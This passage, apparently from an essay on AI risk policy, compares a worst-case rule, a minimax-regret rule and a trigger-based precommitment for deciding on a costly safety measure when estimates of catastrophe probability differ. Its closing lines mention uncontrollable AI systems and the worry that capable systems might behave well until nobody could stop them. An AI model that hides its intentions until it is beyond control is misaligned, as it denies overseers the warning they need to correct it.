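A government could instead use the worst-case rule that escapes Elga's argument. It would find each option's highest expected loss across a range of probabilities, then choose the option for which that loss is lowest. Suppose the range is 0.38% to 12% and the government is considering the £200 trillion measure. If it does nothing, its highest expected loss is 12% of £8,000 trillion, or £960 trillion. If it takes the measure, the figure is £200 trillion plus half of £960 trillion, or £680 trillion. It should therefore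 take the measure, just as it would if it were certain that p was 12%.

Another rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an option's result and the best available result. If p is 0.38%, taking the measure wastes about £185 trillion. If p is 12%, not taking it gives up £280 trillion, so the government should again take the measure. But if the top of the range is 8%, the regret from not taking it is only £120 trillion, and the government should do nothing under this rule. Under the worst-case rule, it should still take the measure. With either rule, the government can act without choosing one value of p, but it has to decide which values are too extreme to include.

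A government could also wait for an observable event and agree beforehand what it will do if the event happens. For example, it might promise to take the £200 trillion measure if an AI system that its developers can't control causes a specified amount of damage. Suppose this event would come before 60% of AI catastrophes, early enough for the measure to work. Waiting for it would remove 30% of the total risk instead of 50%, but the government would pay only if the event happened. People with a lower p would probably expect it to happen less often:

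| Credence in catastrophe | Chance of the trigger event | Expected gain from acting now | Expected gain from waiting for the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 1% | −£185 trillion | £7 trillion |
| 3% | 10% | −£80 trillion | £52 trillion |
| 12% | 40% | £280 trillion | £208 trillion |

All three people would prefer this plan to doing nothing, even though they disagree about p. The most worried person would still rather act now, and the least worried can accept the plan because she thinks the government will probably never have to pay.

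They do have to agree that a warning would probably come before a catastrophe. If the event preceded only 10% of catastrophes, the plan would have a negative expected value for all three. If, as Carlsmith fears, more capable systems behaved well until nobody could stop them, the government would still be waiting for the warning when it was too late to act.
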